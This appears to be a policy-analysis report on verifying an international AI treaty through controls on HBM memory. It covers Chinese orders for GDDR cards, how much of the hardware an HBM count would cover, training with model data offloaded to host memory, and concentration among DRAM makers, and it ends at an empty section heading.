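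Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 are much larger. The Financial Times first reported orders for more than 2 million cards, according to UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*. Reuters then reported more than 3 million from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone, at about $11,400 each, and more than 6 million from all Chinese customers. Three anonymous sources in the Reuters article, carried by The Indian Express as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, say the companies mainly want the cards for inference.

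The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB of GDDR7 and 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* compares it with the B300, an HBM accelerator that the United States bars from sale to China. The B300 has about 3.4 times the memory and 5.7 times the bandwidth. The RTX card also lacks NVLink.

Most of the orders will go unfilled for now. Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027 and that customers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites later, lower figures from Bloomberg of about 1% of the orders over the next few months and 700,000 cards by the end of 2027.

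The order totals probably overstate real demand, because customers who expect to receive only a tenth of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. Chinese regulators have also asked companies whether they need the cards. Nvidia has not confirmed any of the figures. The clearest public evidence is a much smaller agreement to buy 20,000 cards, which Tansun Technology, a listed company in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October 2026.

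### How much computing an HBM control covers

The effect on verification depends on how much AI computing would escape a count of HBM. A simple measure is

coverage = computing capacity of AI processors with HBM / computing capacity of all AI processors

No published data divide the world's AI processors by memory type, so any worldwide figure can only be rough. Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If nearly all of these have HBM, and the 1 million cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026 are added to the total, HBM controls would cover about 95% of the chips. Including RTX Pro servers in other countries would lower that share somewhat. Including every gaming card that could run AI software would lower it much further, but most of those cards are in people's homes and are not used for AI.

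Coverage of China's new supply is already lower. The next table adds different numbers of GDDR cards to the 3.5 million domestic AI chips expected in 2026, all of which are assumed to have HBM. The middle column counts every chip equally, and the last column treats a GDDR card as having half the computing performance of an average domestic chip.

| GDDR cards added | Coverage by number | Coverage by computing |
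|---|---|---|
| 0.7 million (RTX Pro 5500 deliveries by end of 2027) | 83% | 91% |
| 1 million (purchases in 2026) | 78% | 88% |
| 3 million (limit on RTX Pro 5500 production in 2027) | 54% | 70% |
| 6 million (RTX Pro 5500 orders) | 37% | 54% |

In 2026, an HBM count would have covered between three-quarters and nine-tenths of China's new AI chips. If Nvidia could fill every order, the count would cover about half or less. The rows for later years keep domestic supply at its 2026 level, so growth in Chinese production would raise their figures. The figures also leave out the HBM accelerators that Chinese companies import or rent abroad. Tencent alone has a deal to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia.

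Assuming that all domestic chips have HBM probably overstates the number that do. On AI Frontiers' figures, China's Samsung stockpile and its own HBM production in 2026 would supply only about 2.2 million accelerators with eight stacks each, even if Chinese companies had used none of the stockpile before 2026. Some of the 3.5 million chips probably need fewer than eight stacks, and those made abroad may have HBM from elsewhere. Others may have no HBM.

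### Commercial drift and deliberate switching

HBM controls can come to cover a smaller share of accelerators because the market moves to other memory on its own or because buyers switch in response to a restriction. So far the market's own shift has been small. The CPX has been dropped, Crescent Island is at the sampling stage, and Humain's plan for the AI200 amounts to at most 80,000 cards.

The CPX shows how quickly this could change. Nvidia had planned a rack with 72 Rubins and 144 CPX processors. At 4-bit precision, the Rubins would have supplied 72 × 33.3 ≈ 2,400 petaFLOPS and the CPX processors 144 × 20 = 2,880, so processors with HBM would have supplied less than half of the rack's computing capacity. Inspectors could still have found the rack by the HBM in its Rubins. But Nvidia also planned a separate rack containing only CPX processors, and so no HBM, which an operator could have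 placed anywhere in the data center.

Qualcomm is moving away from LPDDR again, though not toward HBM. Its next card, the AI250, stacks memory directly with the processor and should reach 133 TB/s, according to HotHardware's *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner*. Qualcomm calls this design High Bandwidth Compute, and samples are due in mid-2027. A treaty would have to specify whether such stacks count as HBM.

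China's purchases, by contrast, were largely a response to restrictions. When Nvidia launched the 6000D in 2025, Chinese companies showed little interest because, according to The Indian Express, they thought it expensive for its performance and hoped Washington would allow better chips. A year later, those hopes had faded, the 6000D's price in China had doubled, and the same companies were ordering millions of RTX Pro 5500s, which offer similar performance.

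When the United States restricted the H20, an HBM accelerator for the Chinese market, Nvidia planned to replace it with RTX Pro cards, which use GDDR7. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia placed very large orders for GDDR7, mostly with Samsung, which had spare capacity. SK Hynix and Micron could not supply it because they had committed their wafers to HBM and other products.

A treaty that restricted only HBM would create the same incentive to switch to GDDR. Export controls left GDDR cards legal, so Chinese companies could order them openly. Under the MIRI draft, any accelerator counts toward the limit on unmonitored clusters, so a state that switched to GDDR to avoid detection would also have to hide the cards, which would keep their number down. But a state running a secret programme would care less than a business about speed and cost per answer.

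Switching to GDDR is not very expensive. In October 2026, the few resellers who still had an RTX 5090 were charging at least $7,199. Even if matching one H100 took four cards, they would cost about $29,000, slightly less than the roughly $31,000 an H100 cost in 2025. The four cards would use more electricity and need more connections than the H100, which could help inspectors find them by other means.

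A state that builds its own accelerators gains more from switching to GDDR or LPDDR. Accelerators without HBM also don't need advanced packaging, so inspectors can't use either HBM or packaging to detect them. The state's orders for GDDR or LPDDR would be too small to stand out among those for consoles and phones. Inspectors might still detect the accelerators at the processor factory, but they would have no second check to find any they missed there.

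### How far frontier AI still depends on HBM

There is a good case that HBM remains the right target. According to AI Frontiers, every major AI chip maker uses it, including Huawei. Memory companies have been moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM to meet demand. Nvidia has also decided it can do without the CPX for now. Buck said that Rubin accelerators are sufficient for prefill and that the system with LPUs serves only a demanding part of the market.

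Cheaper memory for prefill may increase demand for HBM. Patel and colleagues argue that lower costs lead people to use AI more, which requires more decoding and therefore more HBM. The coverage of HBM controls could then fall while the number of HBM stacks worldwide keeps growing.

Chinese buyers also pay high prices for HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, and that a server with eight H200s, an older HBM accelerator, sold for more than $900,000, about three times its price a year earlier. At the reported price of an RTX Pro 5500, $2.8 million would buy about 245 cards. Those cards were not yet available, so the comparison is imperfect evidence of what buyers prefer. Still, buyers probably wouldn't pay such prices if GDDR cards could do the same work.

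Many of the same companies lease HBM accelerators abroad for training and use GDDR cards at home for inference. This division supports a control on HBM but is becoming less clear. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results. Buck gave the example of a model that writes programs during training, which CPUs then run and score. Writing those programs is inference, so cards bought for inference could do part of the training.

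The argument from frontier training also depends on where a treaty sets its limits. At 8-bit precision, an RTX Pro 6000 performs about 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 1,000 would perform 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second if slow connections limited it to a quarter of its peak, half the efficiency assumed for H100s in the MIRI draft. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which recent frontier models have exceeded, would take almost 13 years. But the draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster would reach that threshold in about 46 days without using any HBM.

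## Training with model data held in ordinary server memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. An RTX Pro 6000, with 96 GB of GDDR7, can run a model of about 90 billion parameters stored at one byte each, but by the usual method it can train one of only about 6 billion. Developers normally split larger models across many accelerators. They can also keep most of the data in host memory, the CPU's DDR or LPDDR, and send it to the accelerator as needed. This technique, called offload, matters for verification because it lets a developer train a large model with much less HBM or GDDR.

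### What training has to store

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and the software measures how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, the software computes a gradient for each parameter, or weight, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would change the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter: the momentum, which tracks recent gradients, and the variance, which tracks their size.

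Most developers train in mixed precision. The accelerator computes with 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimizer keeps 32-bit "master" copies of the weights because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the memory this takes per parameter. The last column applies that count to a model with a trillion parameters.

| Data | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
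|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Momentum | 4 | 4 TB |
| Variance | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

Researchers still use this count, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Some training systems also store a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter. Others don't keep master weights and need 12 bytes. A trillion-parameter model therefore takes 12 to 20 TB, depending on the software.

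Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how much text is in the batch. For GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the data in the table take up 24 GB, and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each adds about 60 GB of activations. Developers can reduce the activations to about 8 GB by saving only some of them, called checkpoints, and recomputing the rest, which requires about a third more computation.

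### Where 16 TB would fit

Holding 16 TB in accelerator memory takes 200 H100s, far more than the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Host memory is easier to obtain. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 to 4 TB as typical for a server with H200 accelerators, so four to eight such servers would be enough. One Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of LPDDR, which could hold three copies of the data.

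Ordinary servers may soon hold nearly as much on their own. In September 2026 Micron demonstrated a 512 GB DDR5 module. A standard server with two CPUs and 24 memory slots could hold 12 TB using these modules (Lilly, 2026, *Micron's Massive 512GB DDR5 Modules Could Turn Servers Into 12TB Memory Monsters*). The trillion-parameter example would need 32 of them in two servers. The module was not ready as of November, when AMD and Intel were still validating it (Evertiq, 2026, *Micron advances memory innovation with ultra-dense module for servers*).

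Micron builds these modules by stacking DRAM dies and connecting them with through-silicon vias, as it does for HBM. This weakens one of the factory checks on HBM, in which inspectors would estimate a factory's HBM capacity by counting the equipment that makes vias. A company could now say that some of the equipment is for DDR5, so inspectors would also have to check which dies go through it.

### How a training step works with offload

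The method in use today goes back to Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*. They started from the observation that the computing in the forward and backward passes grows with both the size of the model and the size of the batch, while the optimizer's work grows only with the size of the model. A CPU is much too slow for the passes but fast enough for the optimizer. With ZeRO-Offload, a step works as follows:

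1. The accelerator holds the 16-bit weights in its own memory and runs the forward pass.
2. It runs the backward pass, starting from the last layer. As soon as the gradients for one layer are ready, it sends them to host memory while it computes the next.
3. The CPU updates the master weights, momentum and variance, which never leave host memory.
4. The CPU converts the new weights to 16 bits and sends them to the accelerator for the next step.

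The accelerator now stores about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, plus activations. The link between CPU and accelerator carries 4 bytes per parameter in each step, 2 in each direction. Ren and colleagues prove that any scheme that offloads a whole category of data must transfer at least this much.

ZeRO-Offload could train a model with 13 billion parameters on one V100, a 2017 Nvidia accelerator with 32 GB of HBM, up from a limit of 1.4 billion without offload. The V100 sustained 40 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) on a 10-billion-parameter model with offload, compared with 30 on the 1.4-billion-parameter model without it. On a server with 16 V100s and 1.5 TB of DDR4, ZeRO-Offload could train a model with 70 billion parameters when the model was also split between the accelerators.

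The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model would alone still fill the memory of 25 H100s. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by moving the weights out of accelerator memory as well and loading them one layer at a time. Each accelerator fetches a different slice of the layer from host memory, and the accelerators then exchange slices over the faster links between them. In a server with 16 V100s, this raised the loading rate from about 12 GB/s to 48 GB/s.

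ZeRO-Infinity also loads weights ahead of time. While the accelerators compute one layer, the system exchanges slices of the next layer between them, loads the second layer ahead from host memory, and copies the third from solid-state drives (SSDs) to host memory. With it, 64 V100s trained a trillion-parameter model at 44 TFLOPS each. Their servers had only 6 TB of host memory in total, so most of the data must have been on SSDs. Using host memory without SSDs, one server with 1.5 TB could train a model with almost 100 billion parameters.

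### Link traffic for a trillion parameters

If all the weights stay in host memory, the accelerators have to load them up to three times per step, once each for the forward pass, recomputing activations and the backward pass. The gradients go back once. At 2 bytes per value, training a trillion-parameter model therefore moves up to 6 TB to the accelerators and 2 TB back in each step. Yuan, Sun and Ye count only one load in *Horizon-LM* (2026), which gives a minimum of 2 TB in each direction, but their later system, MegaTrain, loads the weights again for the backward pass.

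A current PCIe 5.0 link carries at most 64 GB/s in each direction, so one accelerator would need about 94 seconds to load the 6,000 GB of weights. Sixteen accelerators sharing the work would need about 6 seconds. Nvidia's GH200, which joins a Grace CPU to an H100-generation accelerator, has a link that carries 450 GB/s in each direction and would need about 13 seconds on its own.

The transfer costs no time if the accelerator is busy computing meanwhile. The break-even formula for GDDR cards applies here too, with the bandwidth of the link in place of memory bandwidth. Since a 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes and each token uses it in two operations, the formula simplifies to

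break-even tokens = computing speed / link bandwidth

An H100 running at half its 16-bit peak performs 495 trillion operations per second. Over PCIe 5.0, at 64 GB/s, a batch of 495,000 / 64 ≈ 7,700 tokens is enough to hide the transfer behind computation, even if the GPU loads every weight itself. With the GH200's link, 1,100 tokens would be enough in theory. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 4,100 after allowing for delays and other overhead.

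The size of the model cancels out of the formula, since a larger model takes longer both to load and to compute. Offload therefore works as well for a trillion parameters as for ten billion, as long as the accelerator has room for the activations of enough tokens. For a trillion-parameter model with the dimensions ZeRO-Infinity assumes, the activation checkpoints take about 6.5 MB per token, so 7,700 tokens would fill 50 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The software can send checkpoints to host memory too, which takes only 1 or 2 GB/s of bandwidth. It can also split a large batch into pieces, but then it has to reload the weights for each piece.

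Updating the parameters on the CPU also takes time. Lian and colleagues measured 0.61 seconds for a Grace CPU to update 8 billion parameters, which implies about 76 seconds for a trillion, or 5 seconds with sixteen CPUs. By comparison, sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about 17 minutes to compute one step on a million tokens.

### Measured results in 2025 and 2026

On a GH200, ZeRO-Offload left the accelerator idle for 40% to 50% of each step, mostly waiting for the CPU. Lian and colleagues' SuperOffload has the CPU start updating weights before all the gradients have arrived, then checks for errors and undoes the update if it finds any. In a trial with a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 GH200s, updates were undone in only 0.12% of steps after the first thousand.

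SuperOffload's combined improvements raised training speed for a 5-billion-parameter model from 116 to 239 TFLOPS. It was up to 67% faster than training without offload, partly because the freed HBM left room for larger batches. One GH200, with 96 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR5X, could train a model with 25 billion parameters, compared with 3.5 billion using HBM alone, and sixteen GH200s could train one with 200 billion.

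MegaTrain goes further and uses the accelerator's memory as temporary storage for whichever layer it is computing. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues kept the model's width constant and increased its depth from 28 layers (7.6 billion parameters) to 180 layers (43 billion). The space reserved on the accelerator stayed at 3.83 GB, and speed fell by only a fifth. They also trained a model with 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. That model needed 1.44 TB at MegaTrain's 12 bytes per parameter, which is close to the limit, and would not have fit at 16 bytes.

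Yuan and colleagues also tested cards with GDDR. The table compares these with the other measurements.

| System | Accelerator | Host memory | Parameters | TFLOPS per accelerator | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | V100 (32 GB HBM2) | DDR4 | 10 billion | 40 | 32% |
| ZeRO-Infinity | 64 V100s | DDR4 and SSDs | 1 trillion | 44 | 35% |
| SuperOffload | GH200 (96 GB HBM3) | LPDDR5X | 5 billion | 239 | 24% |
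| MegaTrain | GH200 (96 GB HBM3) | LPDDR5X | 14 billion | 264 | 27% |
| MegaTrain | A100 (80 GB HBM2e) | DDR4 | 14 billion | 122 | 39% |
| MegaTrain | RTX A6000 (48 GB GDDR6) | DDR4 | 14 billion | 57 | 37% |
| MegaTrain | RTX 3090 (24 GB GDDR6X) | DDR4 | 14 billion | 30 | 21% |

The A6000, a workstation card from 2020, reached nearly as high a fraction of its peak speed as the A100, which has HBM. Even the RTX 3090, a gaming card, could train a model whose 16-bit weights alone exceed its memory. The details of these two tests are less certain, and the setup may have differed from that of the main experiments, because the reported host memory use of about 104 GB is well below the 168 GB that 12 bytes per parameter would require.

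The newest system, *OOM* (2026), is for mixture-of-experts models. On four H100s, it trained with texts of a million tokens, while MegaTrain and two other systems ran out of accelerator memory at half that length. It also trained a 122-billion-parameter model for which the other three ran out of host memory. On average, it ran 1.6 times as fast as PyTorch's standard offload software on one test platform and 4.1 times as fast on another, and it used as little as a third of the host memory.

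These systems are mainly meant for post-training, or adapting an existing model, rather than training a large model from scratch. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested accuracy by fine-tuning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on math problems. The results were as good as with conventional training, so offload does not seem to harm the model. But showing that a 120-billion-parameter model fits on one accelerator is not evidence that anyone could train it from scratch there in a reasonable time.

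### Memory outside the server

Compute Express Link (CXL) lets a processor use memory beyond its own modules. A CXL memory device contains ordinary DDR and connects over the same kind of link as an accelerator card. The operating system can treat it like regular memory. Several servers can share a pool of these devices, so no single server needs enough memory of its own to meet its peak demand. *TRACE* (2025) cites models in which pooling cuts the effective cost per gigabyte by 50% to 55%.

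CXL memory is much slower than HBM. A single stack of HBM3E delivers roughly 1 TB/s, while even PCIe 7.0, a future version of the link that CXL runs on, has a target of 256 GB/s in each direction.

Delays are also a problem, especially for the optimizer. *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares how long the CPU takes to run Adam with the data in CXL memory and in the server's own DRAM. The times were similar up to about 20 million elements, but beyond that the update took up to nearly four times as long with CXL. The study recommends keeping data that the CPU needs quickly in DRAM and using CXL for the rest. In the trillion-parameter example, the master weights, momentum and variance, which take up 12 of the 16 TB, are the data least suited to CXL.

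A patient developer could use CXL for them anyway. If an update on sixteen CPUs took 20 seconds instead of 5, that would add little to a 17-minute step. The main difficulty for inspectors is that pooled memory may sit in a separate chassis, where checking the modules inside each server would miss it.

### What a count of accelerator memory would miss

Offload replaces the capacity of HBM but not its speed. All the systems described here copy a layer into the accelerator's own HBM or GDDR before computing it. The processor then reads the weights repeatedly for different groups of tokens and writes intermediate results that the next operation reads back, so it moves much more data to and from its own memory than over the link to server memory. Matching the 3.4 TB/s of an H100's HBM would take about 66 ordinary DDR5 modules around one processor, or 46 of Micron's new ones at their top speed.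 The A6000 result suggests that GDDR is a more practical substitute.

Training with model data in host memory affects any rule that limits model size through accelerator memory. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of HBM, enough to train about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. The same accelerators could train 500 billion parameters in two servers with 4 TB of host memory each, or 1.5 trillion with 12 TB each.

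The MIRI draft avoids the problem because it limits computing speed. Holding model data in server memory doesn't make the chips compute faster, so 16 H100s would still need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. For a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter for each token, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train on only about 170 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for a model of this size.

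Adapting an existing model is more realistic. Training the same model on another one billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 18 days if each of the 16 accelerators ran at 240 TFLOPS. The draft would not restrict this, since it is below 10^22 FLOP. But if negotiators expected unmonitored clusters to be too small to retrain the largest published models, offload would undermine that expectation.

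Counting HBM stacks to estimate the number of hidden accelerators still works for existing products, since offload does not change how many stacks an H100 or an Ascend 910C contains. But a state that designs its own accelerators for offload could use fewer stacks in each. If Huawei needed four stacks per accelerator instead of eight, China's stockpile of 13 million Samsung stacks would be enough for about 3.2 million accelerators instead of 1.6 million. Each would have half the memory bandwidth, which hurts training less than it hurts inference for a single user. Inspectors would therefore also have to calculate a higher estimate that assumes fewer stacks per accelerator.

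Adding host memory to the count would not help much, because declared AI servers and ordinary databases also use large amounts of it. A developer without enough DRAM could also store model data on SSDs. ZeRO-Infinity could fine-tune a trillion-parameter model this way on a single server with 16 V100s and only 1.5 TB of DRAM.

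## Who makes and who buys GDDR, LPDDR and DDR

To count GDDR, LPDDR and DDR, a treaty would have to start with the companies that make them. Four companies earn about 97% of the world's DRAM revenue, and three of them also make nearly all HBM. But thousands of manufacturers buy GDDR, LPDDR and DDR, and billions of people own the phones and PCs that contain them.

### Shares of the whole DRAM market

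The table gives each maker's share of DRAM revenue in 2026. The shares are TrendForce estimates reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). CXMT's third-quarter share is instead an estimate by the market tracker Counterpoint Research, reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

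| Maker | Home | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| Micron | United States | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | China | 9.5% | about 9% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| PSMC | Taiwan | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The three Taiwanese companies mostly make older products, such as DDR3 and DDR4, that the large makers are phasing out. PSMC's share covers only the memory it sells itself, but it also makes DRAM under contract for other companies. A treaty would therefore have to bind factory owners as well as chip sellers.

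Revenue is a poor guide to output when prices change quickly. SK Hynix gained almost four points of revenue share in one quarter, mainly because it raised prices sharply for cloud companies. Industry revenue rose by almost a quarter in the same period, but shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

Manufacturers' shares of factory capacity could be quite different from their shares of revenue. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that Samsung produces 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month and that CXMT's planned expansion would take it to about 600,000, although CXMT's revenue is now a quarter of Samsung's. SamMobile (2026) reports that Counterpoint's forecast for 2028, which appears to count shipments, gives CXMT 11% and Samsung 34%.

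The estimates are also uncertain. Counterpoint first put CXMT's second-quarter share at 7% and later revised it to 10%. The market was worth $155 billion that quarter, so the revision amounts to about $4.6 billion of memory. Inspectors would therefore need the companies' own records.

### Concentration by memory type

Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four companies of equal size score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

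The latest quarter with comparable figures for HBM is the second of 2026, in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026):

- HBM: 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913
- all DRAM: 38² + 25² + 24² + 10² + 2² = 2,749

Dividing 10,000 by each score gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is 2.6 for HBM and 3.6 for DRAM.

The DRAM figure includes HBM, but excluding HBM hardly changes it. If HBM made up a fifth of DRAM revenue, the figure for the remaining DRAM would be about 2,700. SK Hynix's share would be smaller, and those of Samsung, Micron and CXMT would be larger.

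Each maker's share of the GDDR7, LPDDR5X or DDR5 market does not appear to be public. The number of makers still sets a minimum concentration score, because the sum of squared market shares is lowest when all makers have equal shares.

| Memory | Main makers | Sum of squared shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 | 3,913 | revenue |
| GDDR7 | 3 | at least 3,333 | number of makers |
| LPDDR5X | 4 | about 2,500 or more | number of makers |
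| DDR5 | at least 4 | probably near 2,700 | all DRAM except HBM |

The three GDDR7 suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix eye gains as GDDR7 prices rise*. Uko (2026), in *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs*, reports that Micron is dropping its 2 GB packages in favour of 3 GB ones for AI processors. That may soon leave only two makers of 2 GB packages, which would put that market at 5,000 or more on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

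In LPDDR, CXMT has joined the other three suppliers to form what TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among Mobile DRAM Suppliers* calls a "Big Four". The true concentration score is probably above the minimum because Samsung is so large. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2025) reports that Samsung held more than half of the smartphone memory market in mid-2025, although that figure includes flash storage. If Samsung also had half of the LPDDR market, the score would be at least 3,300.

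DDR5 is the hardest type to estimate because demand is splitting by country. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* reports that Korean and US makers are concentrating on their main cloud customers while Chinese makers' server DRAM shipments are growing quickly within China. A worldwide average may therefore understate CXMT's share of China's supply.

By this measure, DRAM production is highly concentrated, though less so than HBM production. Both became less concentrated over the year to mid-2026. The score for HBM fell from about 4,760 to 3,910 as Samsung caught up with SK Hynix, and the score for DRAM fell from about 3,110 to 2,750, partly because CXMT grew. The three largest makers' share of the DRAM market fell from more than 95% in 2024 to 87% in the third quarter of 2026, so a treaty that bound only those three would leave out about an eighth of the market by revenue.

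### Where the memory goes

At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, revenue of nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to a total output of about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 billion gigabytes. At that rate, the industry makes about 50 billion gigabytes a year.

The next table divides this total roughly by product. The unit numbers are round estimates for a normal year. Memory per phone is TrendForce's forecast average for 2026, as relayed in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (vasudev-gm, 2026). The other capacities are assumptions based on common products.

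| Product | Units a year | DRAM per unit (GB) | Total (billion GB) | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.2 billion | 8.5 | 10.2 | LPDDR |
| PCs | 250 million | 16 | 4.0 | DDR, LPDDR |
| Cars | 90 million | 8 | 0.7 | LPDDR, DDR |
| Consoles | 40 million | 16 | 0.6 | GDDR, LPDDR |
| Graphics cards | 40 million | 12 | 0.5 | GDDR |
| Servers and all other uses | – | – | about 34 | DDR, HBM, LPDDR |

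Servers probably account for most of the memory in the last row, although server makers sell only around 15 million machines a year. Even if PCs, cars, consoles and graphics cards used twice as much memory as the table shows, more than half of all DRAM would still go to servers and other uses.

AI's share of each type is harder to establish. Based on forecasts for Nvidia's systems, AI servers may take between a fifth and a third of LPDDR in 2027. For GDDR, the RTX Pro 5500, which has 84 GB of memory, gives a rough idea. If Nvidia delivered 700,000 of these cards, they would contain 59 million gigabytes. At the production limit of 3 million cards, they would contain 252 million. If these cards were added to the graphics cards in the table, they would hold between a tenth and a third of the combined memory.

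No comparable estimate exists for DDR5, partly because the same server can run a database one day and AI agents the next. Agents also need more CPUs. IT之家 reports that Counterpoint found the ratio of GPUs to CPUs in AI data centers has fallen from 4:1 to 2:1 and is moving toward 1:1. AI could therefore use more ordinary DRAM even if the number of accelerators stays the same.

### What a treaty gains from having few makers

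Because so few companies make DRAM, a treaty would need few signatories to cover them. South Korea, the United States and China have jurisdiction over companies with 97% of DRAM revenue, and Taiwan has jurisdiction over nearly all the rest. The same governments would have to take part in any serious agreement on AI. Inspectors would also have a manageable number of factories to visit, most of them in East Asia.

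The makers' sales records are just as useful, because every first sale leaves an invoice with the buyer, the quantity and a part number that identifies the type of memory. Large customers also increasingly sign multi-year contracts. According to Evertiq, price ceilings in such contracts cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, so for much of the market inspectors could compare deliveries with commitments made long before.

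Commercial analysts already collect similar information. Counterpoint sells a quarterly tracker that divides the memory market by brand, application and type, in bits and revenue. With legal access to invoices, a treaty body could produce a more reliable version and compare it with the wafers that inspectors see going into each factory.

The parties to a treaty could also enforce its rules through the makers. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster, the parties could tell every major maker to stop supplying its operator. If there were hundreds of makers, some would probably ignore such an order.

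### What the makers do not know

A memory maker's records end with the first sale. Samsung knows how many LPDDR packages it sold to a phone company, but not whether all of them went into phones. Inspectors could not recount the memory later, as they can with HBM, because they could never open millions of phones or gaming PCs.

A secret programme also needs very little memory compared with normal production. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the world's factories take about 80 seconds to make enough DRAM for a thousand accelerators with 128 GB each.

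A programme that used GDDR7 could take it from gaming cards without approaching a memory maker. A teardown in TweakTown's *Micron chips spotted for the first time on NVIDIA RTX 50-series GPU* found four 2 GB packages on an RTX 5060, a gaming card that cost about $320 in June 2026. A thousand accelerators with sixteen packages each would need the memory from 4,000 such cards, which would cost about $1.3 million. Removing the packages takes skill, but the Chinese workshops that move processors between boards could probably do it.

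Supplier concentration therefore helps most against large diversions. A state that wanted a million hidden accelerators with 128 GB each would need 128 million GB of memory, or about 1% of a quarter's output. A single customer would have trouble explaining an order of that size, though a state could spread it over several years and many companies.

### Why makers might help or resist

Competition law limits how DRAM makers could share their records, because it generally restricts what rivals can tell each other about their current prices, customers and quantities. DRAM makers also have a history of collusion. In 2005 Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and paid a $300 million fine. SK Hynix, then called Hynix, paid $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors.

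These rules would not normally prevent each company from reporting separately to a government or a treaty body. The recipient would have to keep the reports apart and publish only totals, after a delay. It would also have to keep customers' orders confidential, since Nvidia's GDDR7 orders, for example, could reveal how many cards it planned to make.

Reporting sales afterwards would burden the makers much less than getting approval beforehand. In 2025 the United States decided to end the general waivers that allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to supply their factories in China. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted by chipbriefing (2025) in *Weekly*, about 1,000 licences a year would replace them. The paperwork would take less than 500 hours, but companies feared that slow approvals would interrupt production because factories need regular deliveries of materials. Requiring prior approval for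 every sale of phone memory would create the same risk on a much larger scale.

Losing civilian customers might seem a minor worry for the makers at present. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) finds that they are prioritizing servers over PCs and phones. AI parts are few but bring in most of the memory industry's revenue, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

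An agreement that limited AI would cut into memory makers' most profitable sales and leave them more dependent on customers who build phones and PCs, the products that a wider memory control would burden. Memory makers would then have good reason to resist any rule that drove those customers away.

Customers switch when the large makers stop serving them. CXMT became the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an older phone memory, as Korean and US companies cut production, according to TrendForce's *CXMT*. Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government for permission to use CXMT's chips. A treaty that imposed checks on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron but not on CXMT would probably speed up this shift and leave inspectors with less of the market to monitor. Negotiators should therefore seek the same rules for CXMT, as the established makers would.

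### Whether GDDR7 is the best candidate

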